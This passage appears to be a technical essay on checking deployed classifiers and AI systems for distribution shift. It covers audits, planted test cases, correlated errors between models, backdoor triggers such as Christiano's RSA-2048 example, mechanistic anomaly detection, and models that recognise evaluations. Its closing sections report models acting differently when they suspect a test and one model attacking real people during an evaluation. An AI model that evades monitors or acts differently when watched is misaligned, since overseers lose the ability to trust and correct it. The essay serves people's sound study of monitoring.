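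Then they kept the requests the same and turned some of the confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting cannot help here, because every input is as common as before. When 5% of those answers became errors, recalibrating on new labels brought accuracy to 91.3%, with 51.7% of requests answered. At 10%, the system could not certify any threshold and abstained on every request.

Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that, unlike the label-free tests, received labels for 5% of requests. When 2.5% of the confident correct answers became errors, it detected the shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If each probe is one request, the monitor received about 100 labels over 2,000 probes, and the shift added only two or three errors to the labeled answers.

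### How much silence is worth

If a martingale reaches $100, the hospital has strong evidence against exchangeability, because this would happen at most 1% of the time if the scans were exchangeable. Silence is evidence only against the shifts that the test would probably have caught. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular harmful shift has occurred. It runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the test raises no alarm. The chance of the shift then depends on the test's detection rate, or power, against it:

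| Detection rate for the shift | Chance of the shift after silence |
|---|---|
| 92%, as for the Detectron with 50 new photographs | 2% |
| 35%, as for the Detectron with 10 | 15% |
| 5%, as for any test when the inputs have not changed | 20% |

The hospital cannot measure the detection rate for a disease that nobody has seen, but it can test the monitor on a known one. It can leave a rare disease out of training, mix archived scans of it into ordinary batches and count the alarms. This gives the detection rate for that disease at that frequency. The hospital can apply the same rate to a new disease only if it assumes that the monitor will respond to both in much the same way, which ordinary scans cannot confirm. The assumption is easier to defend for a new scanner, whose effect engineers can imitate, than for a disease with unknown signs.

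## Which checks on a detector are independent of its calibration

A check is independent of a detector to the extent that it still works when the detector fails. A test martingale computed from the detector's scores can fail along with it. If a new disease leaves the scores of a hospital's detector unchanged, neither the detector nor the martingale raises an alarm.

A formula shows how much independence is worth. Take the scans that the guard ought to flag. Let p₁ be the share it misses, p₂ the share the check misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for two language models that accept the same false claim, but it holds for any guard and check:

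share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the guard misses 10% of these scans and the check misses 5%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.5%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss about 2.5%. At worst, the guard misses every scan the check misses. Both then miss 5%, and the two together catch no more than the check alone.

The hospital can measure all three numbers on known diseases, but a new disease can change them. If neither the guard nor the check uses the features in which the disease appears, both will miss nearly every case, even if their misses were unrelated before. The argument for independence therefore has to be based on how the check works, especially what information it uses.

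### Random audits

The hospital can draw scans at random from those the guard passed and have radiologists diagnose them. This check requires no assumption that deployment data resemble the calibration data, because the sample comes from deployment. It also works after a conditional shift, such as a new criterion for pneumonia, as long as the radiologists apply the new criterion.

The cost follows from a short calculation. Suppose the classifier misreads a share r of the passed scans. The chance that n randomly chosen scans include no misread ones is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below r after finding no errors, the hospital needs this chance to be at most 5%:

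n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r), or roughly 3/r.

If the radiologists find no errors, an audit needs 299 scans to establish an error rate below 1% and 29,956 to establish one below 1 in 10,000. An audit that allows for one error needs 473 scans to establish a rate below 1%.

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 scans a day and its guard passes 990 of them. If radiologists reread ten of the passed scans a day, they would finish the smaller audit in a month, but the larger one would take more than eight years. To finish the larger audit in a month, they would have to reread almost every scan the guard passed, so the classifier would save them almost no work.

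The result covers the average error rate over the period the hospital sampled. If 29,700 scans passed in April and fewer than 1% were misread, there could still have been almost 300 errors, all on the same day. Applying April's result to May brings back the assumption that the two months are alike. The sample also has to be random, so the calculation no longer holds if radiologists pick the scans that look odd to them.

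An average can also hide a high error rate in one group of patients. Priye and colleagues calculated how many labeled answers it takes to certify that each of 50 groups has an error rate below 10%, with 95% confidence that all the certificates are correct and an 80% chance of certifying any given group. A group with a true error rate of 5% needs 450 answers. A group with a true rate of 9% needs 13,407, or about 670,000 for 50 such groups. The number of answers grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the 10% limit, and that gap is one-fifth as large in the second case. A hospital may therefore be unable to collect enough labeled answers to certify a guard that does meet its target.

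### Tracking the error rate

A hospital that receives diagnoses continuously does not have to wait for the end of the month. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a test that it can update after every diagnosis:

1. From old labeled scans, compute an upper confidence limit on the classifier's original error rate.
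2. After each new diagnosis, compute a lower confidence limit on the average error rate since deployment began. The method for computing these limits makes it likely that all of them hold at once, however long the test runs.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance.

If the average error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen δ. The proof requires the new cases to be independent of each other, but their distribution may keep changing in any way, and the diagnoses may arrive late. If only some scans get a diagnosis, the hospital has to choose those scans at random.

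This test, unlike a test martingale on the scores, is designed to ignore harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it altered ones and tested for a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Of the changes they tried, only moving the digits within the frame consistently triggered the alarm, although a person would arguably find that change the mildest.

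The test responds slowly to a late shift because it averages over the whole deployment. Suppose the error rate is 2% for the first 10,000 diagnosed scans and then jumps to 12%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the average must pass 7%, which takes at least another 10,000 diagnosed scans. As with the martingales, the hospital can react faster by starting a new test at every scan, but the guarantee then covers only the average wait for a false alarm, which is at least 1/δ scans. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method, whose expected delay is shorter for larger rises in the error rate.

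Cheap machine labels can make a small number of human ones go further. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a second model label many inputs, then use human labels to correct its bias. Suppose a second classifier's labels imply that the hospital's classifier misread 3% of 30,000 passed scans. Radiologists also diagnose 300 of these scans at random. On those 300, the second classifier's labels imply an error rate of 2%, but the radiologists find 4%. The corrected estimate is

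3% + (4% − 2%) = 5%.

This estimate is right on average no matter how bad the second classifier is. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise, and the method can then give that classifier's labels less weight. The second classifier may have the same blind spots as the first, but the radiologists' sample corrects for them.

### Errors the auditor cannot see, and errors that come first

All of this assumes that the auditor knows the right answer. Suppose radiologists recognize only half of the classifier's errors because the disease is new to them too. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, the hospital then needs 598 clean readings instead of 299. If they recognize none of the errors, no sample is large enough. The hospital could instead wait to see which patients become ill, which doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the scan but may take months.

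An audit also finds errors only after the guard has passed them. If radiologists check a random 5% of passed scans, the audit will miss an average of 19 misread scans before it finds one, however long the errors take to accumulate. A hospital can accept this if doctors have time to correct the diagnoses. If an error can't be undone, somebody has to check the answer before the system acts on it, so the system can no longer act alone.

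### Planted cases

Random audits reveal little about the detection rate when novel inputs are rare. If one scan in 10,000 shows a new disease, a sample of 299 will probably contain none. The hospital can instead plant archived scans of a known disease that it left out of training and calibration. It should keep the results out of patients' records. If the guard flags 360 of 400 planted scans, its detection rate for scans like these is 90%, give or take about 3 percentage points.

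Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto some of the images of passengers' bags. The system records whether the screener notices the item and immediately shows the screener the result. Under EU rules, a screener who finds too few of the planted items has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

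*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared how well screeners at a European airport detected planted images with how well they did in more realistic covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The data included about 1.2 million responses to planted images from 728 screeners over four years, and the results of 1,184 covert tests. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. Detection rates for planted images were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but somewhat overestimated how many real threats they would find.

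One possible reason is that planted items can look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, and 34% showed either a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws seem to matter less than one might expect. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) estimated that removing badly aligned items would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

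Familiarity with the planted images is another possible reason. Hit rates on these images rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from repeated images.

A hospital can run into both problems. The detector may flag archived scans because they carry traces of old software rather than because of the disease. And if engineers use the results to adjust the detector, the planted diseases will no longer be novel to it, so the hospital would have to reserve some diseases for later tests.

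Even a perfectly realistic planted case measures detection only for its own kind. In the covert tests, the odds of finding a knife were about half the odds of finding a gun, after adjustment for the difficulty of the test and other conditions. The odds of detection in the hardest tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest. Detection can vary much more between kinds for a learned detector. The combined monitor of Feng and colleagues caught 90% of one held-out kind of failure and under 1% of another. An average detection rate across planted cases therefore depends on which kinds the tester chose.

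Buser and colleagues also advise airports against replacing covert tests with planted images. Covert tests cover the whole checkpoint, including hand searches, while planted images test only how well a screener reads an X-ray. Similarly, a hospital that plants scans only at the detector does not learn whether a flagged scan reaches a radiologist in time.

### Operating limits, separate sensors and simple fallbacks

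Some checks involve no learning. The hospital can list the conditions under which the classifier may give an answer, such as adult patients, two named scanner models and a certain range of exposures. Engineers of automated vehicles call such a list an operational design domain. A short program compares each scan's record with the list and refers any scan outside it to a radiologist, whatever its novelty score. If the hospital buys a scanner model that is not on the list, the program refers its images to a radiologist from the first scan.

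This check needs no calibration set, so drift in the scores cannot weaken it. But it covers only conditions that someone thought to list and that the record contains. A patient with the new disease may well be an adult on an approved scanner at a normal exposure, and so pass the check. The check also depends on the classifier working throughout the conditions the list allows, which the hospital has tested only on past patients.

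A separate sensor can help if the condition that disables the main one doesn't affect it. For example, glare can wash out a camera's image without affecting a radar. A car that perceives the road with cameras alone, like the Teslas under investigation, has no such backup. Separate hardware can also share a weakness. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

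They also describe two systems with simple fallbacks. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a fixed amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could continue the flight and land using backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, two programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. Neither system had to identify which program was wrong, because the fallback was safe in either case.

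A safe fallback is harder to arrange for many learned systems. A train that stops at a red signal is usually safe, but a car that stops on a motorway in fog may not be. A hospital can fall back on its radiologists, but if a distribution shift causes the detector to refer all 1,000 of the day's scans to them, urgent cases may wait too long. A fallback also does nothing until a check activates it, so if the detector misses a new disease, it won't refer those scans to the radiologists.

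Limits that always apply avoid this last problem. A factory robot with motors too weak to injure anyone is safe to stand beside even in situations its designers never imagined, and it needs no detector to recognize them. But it can never lift anything heavy, even in the situations they planned for. A comparable limit for the classifier would let it change the order in which radiologists read scans but never dismiss one.

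### Programs written separately

Simple checks cannot show whether a diagnosis is right, so engineers often add a second system that does the same job as the first. In the software version of this idea, called N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system compares the outputs or takes a majority vote. The usual calculation of the benefit assumes that the versions fail independently.

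Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests.

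On 1,255 of the million tests, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests, so a common teacher does not explain the shared failures.

The mistakes suggest why working separately was not enough. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

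Two detectors built by teams that had no contact can still fail together, because the same cases are hard for both. Suppose half of all novel scans are easy and half are hard, and each detector misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Within each group, the two detectors' misses are independent. Each detector misses 50% of the scans overall, so if their misses were also independent overall, both would miss 25% of the scans. Instead, both miss (0.1² + 0.9²)/2, or 41%.

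The second program in the 1986 experiment was still useful. The counts imply that a randomly chosen program failed on about 702 tests in a million, while two randomly chosen programs both failed on about 13. Joint failures were about 36 times as common as they would have been if the programs had failed independently, but comparing the two programs would still have exposed about 98% of one program's failures. The lack of independence is therefore much more a reason to distrust the calculated reliability than a reason to do without a second version.

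Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misstated what it did. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson wrote that the result may not extend to other programs. Butler and Finelli argue more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for extremely reliable systems. By the formula for audits, showing that two versions fail together less than once in a billion cases would take about 3 billion tests without a joint failure. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions easy to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

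### Learned models as checks on each other

Learned models can also fail together because their developers often use similar data and methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models with more answer options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and other shared characteristics. Replacing a weak checking model with a stronger one may therefore make the checker's errors more like those of the system it checks.

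This problem affects any audit that uses a model in place of a person. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key to grade other models. Wrong answers counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake, so it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Surprising outcomes account for part of both correlations, since they make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

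A majority vote among models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Feng and colleagues' ensemble of five safety classifiers also did no better than a single classifier.

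A guard can also use the same models by abstaining when they disagree. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, so requiring unanimity would have kept wrong answers to at most 1.6% of the questions. However, a single weak model could then make the guard abstain on questions the others had answered correctly. The 1.6% limit also comes from familiar legal questions, and the models could agree on a wrong answer far more often under a shift that misleads all of them.

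Choosing models from different developers can make their errors less correlated without much reducing the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on judging whether claims were true. They read each model's judgment from its internal activations with a simple classifier, or probe. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the formula, the shared error also depends on how often each model is wrong, so pairing a model with a less accurate one from another family can cancel the benefit of a lower correlation.

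Accuracy made more difference. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced the models' written answers with probes, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers, so the whole improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy.

They also found a way to expose some shared errors without labels. They give both models two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. For written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 11% were.

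This test relies on logic rather than a calibration set, so it stays valid under any shift. It misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent. Most of the remaining errors of models trained to avoid contradictions are of this kind.

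## What happens when the shift is chosen to pass the detector

If a hospital tests its detector on 2,995 scans of a known disease and the detector flags them all, the hospital can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 such scan in 1,000. That figure applies to scans drawn at random. It gives much less assurance against a person or program that can try many inputs and keep one that passes.

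### Searching for a miss

Suppose a guard misses exactly 1 novel input in 1,000, and a search covers 5,000 candidates that pass or fail independently. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%.

On average, five inputs get through the detector. Its miss rate on random inputs is still 0.1%, but the input the search selects is not random.

The chance that at least one of N candidates gets past the detector is at most N times the miss rate, whether or not the candidates are independent. If the detector is to hold a search of 5,000 candidates to a 1% chance of success, it can miss only about 2 inputs in a million. Confirming a rate that low would take about 1.5 million planted cases without a miss.

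The 99.3% figure assumes the candidates are different enough. If all 5,000 are near-copies, the guard will pass or flag them together, and the chance that any gets through stays close to 0.1%. A searcher who learns from each failure can do better than independent tries would. The figure also assumes the searcher gets 5,000 tries. If the operator closes an account after its first flagged input, each account has only a 0.1% chance of success, so limiting attempts can help more than improving the detector. The limit fails if the searcher can test candidates without the operator seeing them.

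The transductive guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues holds even against an adversary who sees the classifier. But it only limits the share of a batch that the system gets wrong, and an attacker may need only one error in 10,000 inputs.

### People, optimizers and rare cues

Human attackers stop when success isn't worth the search, so it is more useful to know how long skilled people take to find a miss than how often random inputs get through. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues had people use a software tool to search for failures in a classifier meant to filter injuries out of generated stories, and trained the classifier on such failures. Such a search tests the classifier only against the people who took part, and later attackers may be more skilled or more patient.

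Selection can also happen unintentionally. Suppose a planning program generates 5,000 plans for each task and carries out the highest-scoring plan that its guard passes. One plan in ten is harmful, and the harmful plans score highest because they skip precautions. The guard misses 1 harmful plan in 1,000, independently of the others. A random plan has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful and getting through. But each task produces about 500 harmful plans, so there is a 39% chance that at least one gets through, in which case the program carries out a harmful plan. With the same guard, this chance rises as the program generates more plans, and at 50,000 per task it is over 99%.

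Training can have a similar effect over a longer period. The forum post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* argues that penalizing bad behavior wherever testers find it may only move that behavior to inputs the testers do not cover. The frozen reserve described earlier prevents a detector from learning from its own mistakes, but it does not stop the protected system from changing in this way.

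A third possibility is that a system behaves well on almost every input but badly when the input contains one rare cue. The cue may be harmless in itself and appear in ordinary use, so the failure can occur without anyone searching for a weakness in the detector.

### A cue that no test can contain

The worst case of this kind comes from Paul Christiano. Suppose a model behaves well unless it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Anyone who has the factors can confirm them with one multiplication, but a random guess at one of them would be right less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries.

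Developers might train a second model, an adversary, to find inputs that cause bad behavior, and penalize the first model for each one found. According to the argument quoted in *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, the adversary could understand the model perfectly and still fail, because it would have to factor the number to produce the input. A calibration set would almost certainly miss the cue too, because the cue has a negligible probability under any distribution the developers sample from unless they already know the primes. If somebody later publishes the factorization, the cue can suddenly become common.

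A novelty detector that doesn't multiply the two 309-digit numbers can't distinguish the right pair from a wrong one. It could catch the cue only by flagging every input that contains two numbers of that length, and only if its designers had thought of this kind of cue.

The post acknowledges that its example is contrived, but uses it as the clearest case of a common problem. Many future events would show a system that it is no longer in training, and developers can't predict or simulate them all. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* starts from the same concern that a model can do well throughout training and still behave unacceptably on some input. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, makes the general point that training for good average performance does not necessarily control rare disasters,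 and that there are too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

One commenter on the post suggested letting the adversary edit the model's internals. If the model contains a rule of the form "if RSA-2048 is factored, do harm", a small edit would turn it into "do harm" and expose the rule. The same test might wrongly flag a harmless model that contains a circuit for predicting a hostile opponent. Another reply was that the rule could be heavily disguised, since checking whether two circuits compute the same thing takes a lot of computation in general. It is also not enough for the adversary to name a condition under which the model would misbehave, because that condition might be impossible.

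### Whether the machinery already runs in training

Christiano nevertheless sees a reason for hope in how training produces such a model. The argument concerns failures in which a system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, makes a part of the network capable only by exercising it. Christiano concludes, in a passage quoted in *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, that a part that almost never does anything in training "can't be intelligent". A competent failure must therefore use parts that already run in training, under conditions that make them produce a different result.

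In the RSA example, the primes never appear in training. But the model plans constantly, and its check for the primes presumably runs constantly too, coming out negative every time. An engineer who could read the network well enough might find the check without ever seeing the primes.

The person who started the discussion turned this into a stronger conjecture: a system too far from its training to be aligned won't act intelligently either. If that were true, a robot in strange surroundings might be clumsy but not skillfully harmful. One reply rejected the conjecture outright. Machinery that works in training keeps doing the same thing afterwards, but it may no longer serve the same goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues give examples in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels with a coin at the far end learned to run to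 the end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran and jumped well but often ignored the coin.

Another objection in the discussion is that everything a network does depends on simplifications that hold in training, and the ones its good behavior depends on may fail sooner than the ones its skills depend on. A situation can also be new as a whole while each specialized part of the network still gets the kind of input it received in training.

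These objections refute the conjecture but not the narrower claim. The narrower claim's weakness is that it assumes a lot about where the harmful behavior came from. A backdoor is behavior that someone deliberately builds into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a trigger. The mechanism behind it might be inactive on ordinary inputs. According to the reply that rejected the conjecture, there is very little hope of detecting arbitrary backdoors before anyone has seen an example of the trigger.

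### Mechanistic anomaly detection

If a harmful failure has to use a model's familiar internal mechanisms in an unfamiliar way, a detector could monitor those mechanisms instead of the input. Christiano described this idea, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022).

ARC's example is a model that predicts what the security cameras in a vault will show. In a trusted set of examples, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. Now the model predicts, for some new plan, that the cameras will again show a diamond, but only because a thief will have left a fake. The predicted pictures are the same and the reason is different. In ARC's notation, f(x) is a number that describes the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a diamond on camera, and E[f] is its average over the trusted set. For a new input x\*, the detector has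 to determine how much of the difference

f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the same causes that make f vary within the trusted set. If much of it does not, the detector raises an alarm.

How unusual an input looks doesn't determine whether the model processes it in the normal way. In principle, this detector would therefore pass slightly sharper scans from a new scanner if the classifier still judged them by the state of the lungs. It would flag a scan that the classifier called healthy because of a clinic's stamp in the corner. But it would miss the new disease from the earlier example of a silent failure, because the classifier calls those scans healthy for its usual reason: it finds no sign of any disease it was trained to recognize. The method is meant for systems that can do the right thing but do something else, and it helps little when a system never learned to do the right thing.

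ARC conceded in 2022 that it had no adequate definition of an "explanation" for a model's behavior. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that researchers first need to know what counts as one mechanism within a network, and that common methods identify active features rather than the mechanisms that produce them. A researcher at ARC points out that checking a network one neuron at a time would not work, because deception would be in how the parts interact.

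### Experiments up to 2026

Nobody can reliably supply a model that deceives on its own, so researchers build models that behave in two known ways. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models that answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and make systematic errors when the name is Bob. It fitted a Mahalanobis detector to internal signals from Alice's easy questions, then tested whether the detector could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The reference questions were deliberately easier than the test questions because people may be able to verify answers only to easy ones. A later study, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many kinds of internal signal and scoring rule. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

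*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) has the strongest results so far. Its detector makes many small random changes to the model's weights, rather than looking at activations, and records how each change affects the model's loss on the new input and on every trusted example. It computes the new input's loss by treating the model's own answer as correct. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The basic score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted examples, and a low score indicates an anomaly.

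Defenses for image classifiers with backdoors were rated on a scale where 0.5 means the defense does nothing and 1 means it blocks a fully successful attack without lowering accuracy. The best new detector that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. Comparing all the test inputs with each other raised the average to 0.97. In these tests, the backdoors were created by altering 5% of the training data. When only 0.1% was altered, the single-input detector averaged 0.63 and the best earlier method 0.59.

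For language models, Keenan and colleagues report AUROC. The table compares their detector with the best of four activation-based detectors, all on the same small Gemma model.

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase, after 4,096 training examples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A fact about the user that the model has to infer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A model trained to hide the trigger's effect on its activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

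These figures are impressive, but the last row describes a defense against activation-based detectors, and the new detector does not use activations. Nobody in that experiment chose the backdoor to pass it. The ratings for image models also depend on thresholds that Keenan and colleagues chose to give the best result, and an operator who has never seen the attack cannot choose thresholds that way.

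The method also takes much more compute than a detector that reads activations once. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running it only on inputs flagged by a lightweight monitor with a low threshold. An attack that passes the lightweight monitor would then never reach the better one.

### The trusted set as a calibration set

The operator still has to set a threshold, which again requires the calibration assumption. One option that Keenan and colleagues mention is to allow 5% false alarms on the trusted set. As with any calibration set, that rate carries over to deployment only if ordinary new inputs are exchangeable with held-out trusted ones. They also suggest adapting the threshold to the scores seen in use, but this runs into the two-world problem.

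The trusted set also defines what is normal. Future inputs can differ from those in the set as long as the classifier handles them by the same mechanisms, which is a weaker requirement than for an ordinary calibration set. However, the mechanisms must be trusted as well as the outputs, and they are harder to check. Radiologists can confirm that a diagnosis is right, but they cannot confirm from the scan why the classifier gave it. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge this requirement and that suitable examples may be hard to get. In their tests, detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the backdoor's trigger.

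The problem is more serious if the same mechanism produces both the system's normal behavior and the harm. If a system behaves well throughout the trusted set because that is currently the best way to gain influence, then when it later does harm to gain influence, it is arguably acting for its normal reason. A narrower definition of "normal" might separate the two cases, but it would also flag more harmless novelty, such as a guard robot stopping a thief who has brought an unfamiliar drill. ARC hopes that the mechanisms behind honest and strategic behavior differ enough to tell them apart. The backdoor experiments cannot show whether they do, because the researchers created the difference themselves.

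### Models that recognize tests

Developers calibrate many language-model guards on test runs. If the model can tell a test run from real use, the two are not exchangeable, and the model can behave differently in each. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Frontier models in that benchmark distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 when the transcripts showed a model working as an agent.

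Newer models often consider whether they are being evaluated. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model did so in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this testing. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

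A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure closer to behavior, the share of Anthropic's audit transcripts in which a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice. That share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behavior.

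Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves in 1% of runs when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of calibration runs and 10% of real ones, developers will measure a misbehavior rate of 0.1%, but the rate in use will be 0.9%. The two rates would be equal if the model behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test, which Cheema calls evaluation invariance.

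Researchers have some ways to check whether a model recognizes a test and behaves differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that altered a model's activations and made its behavior in tests more like its behavior in deployment. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam mentions a test in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak evaluation, but the report notes that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

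A model can also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons as if the situation were a simulation.

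Random audits of real traffic avoid part of this problem. If auditors choose which cases to check only after the model has acted, nothing in a case can identify it as a test. But a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, which are not publicly known, would still pass every audit until someone published them.
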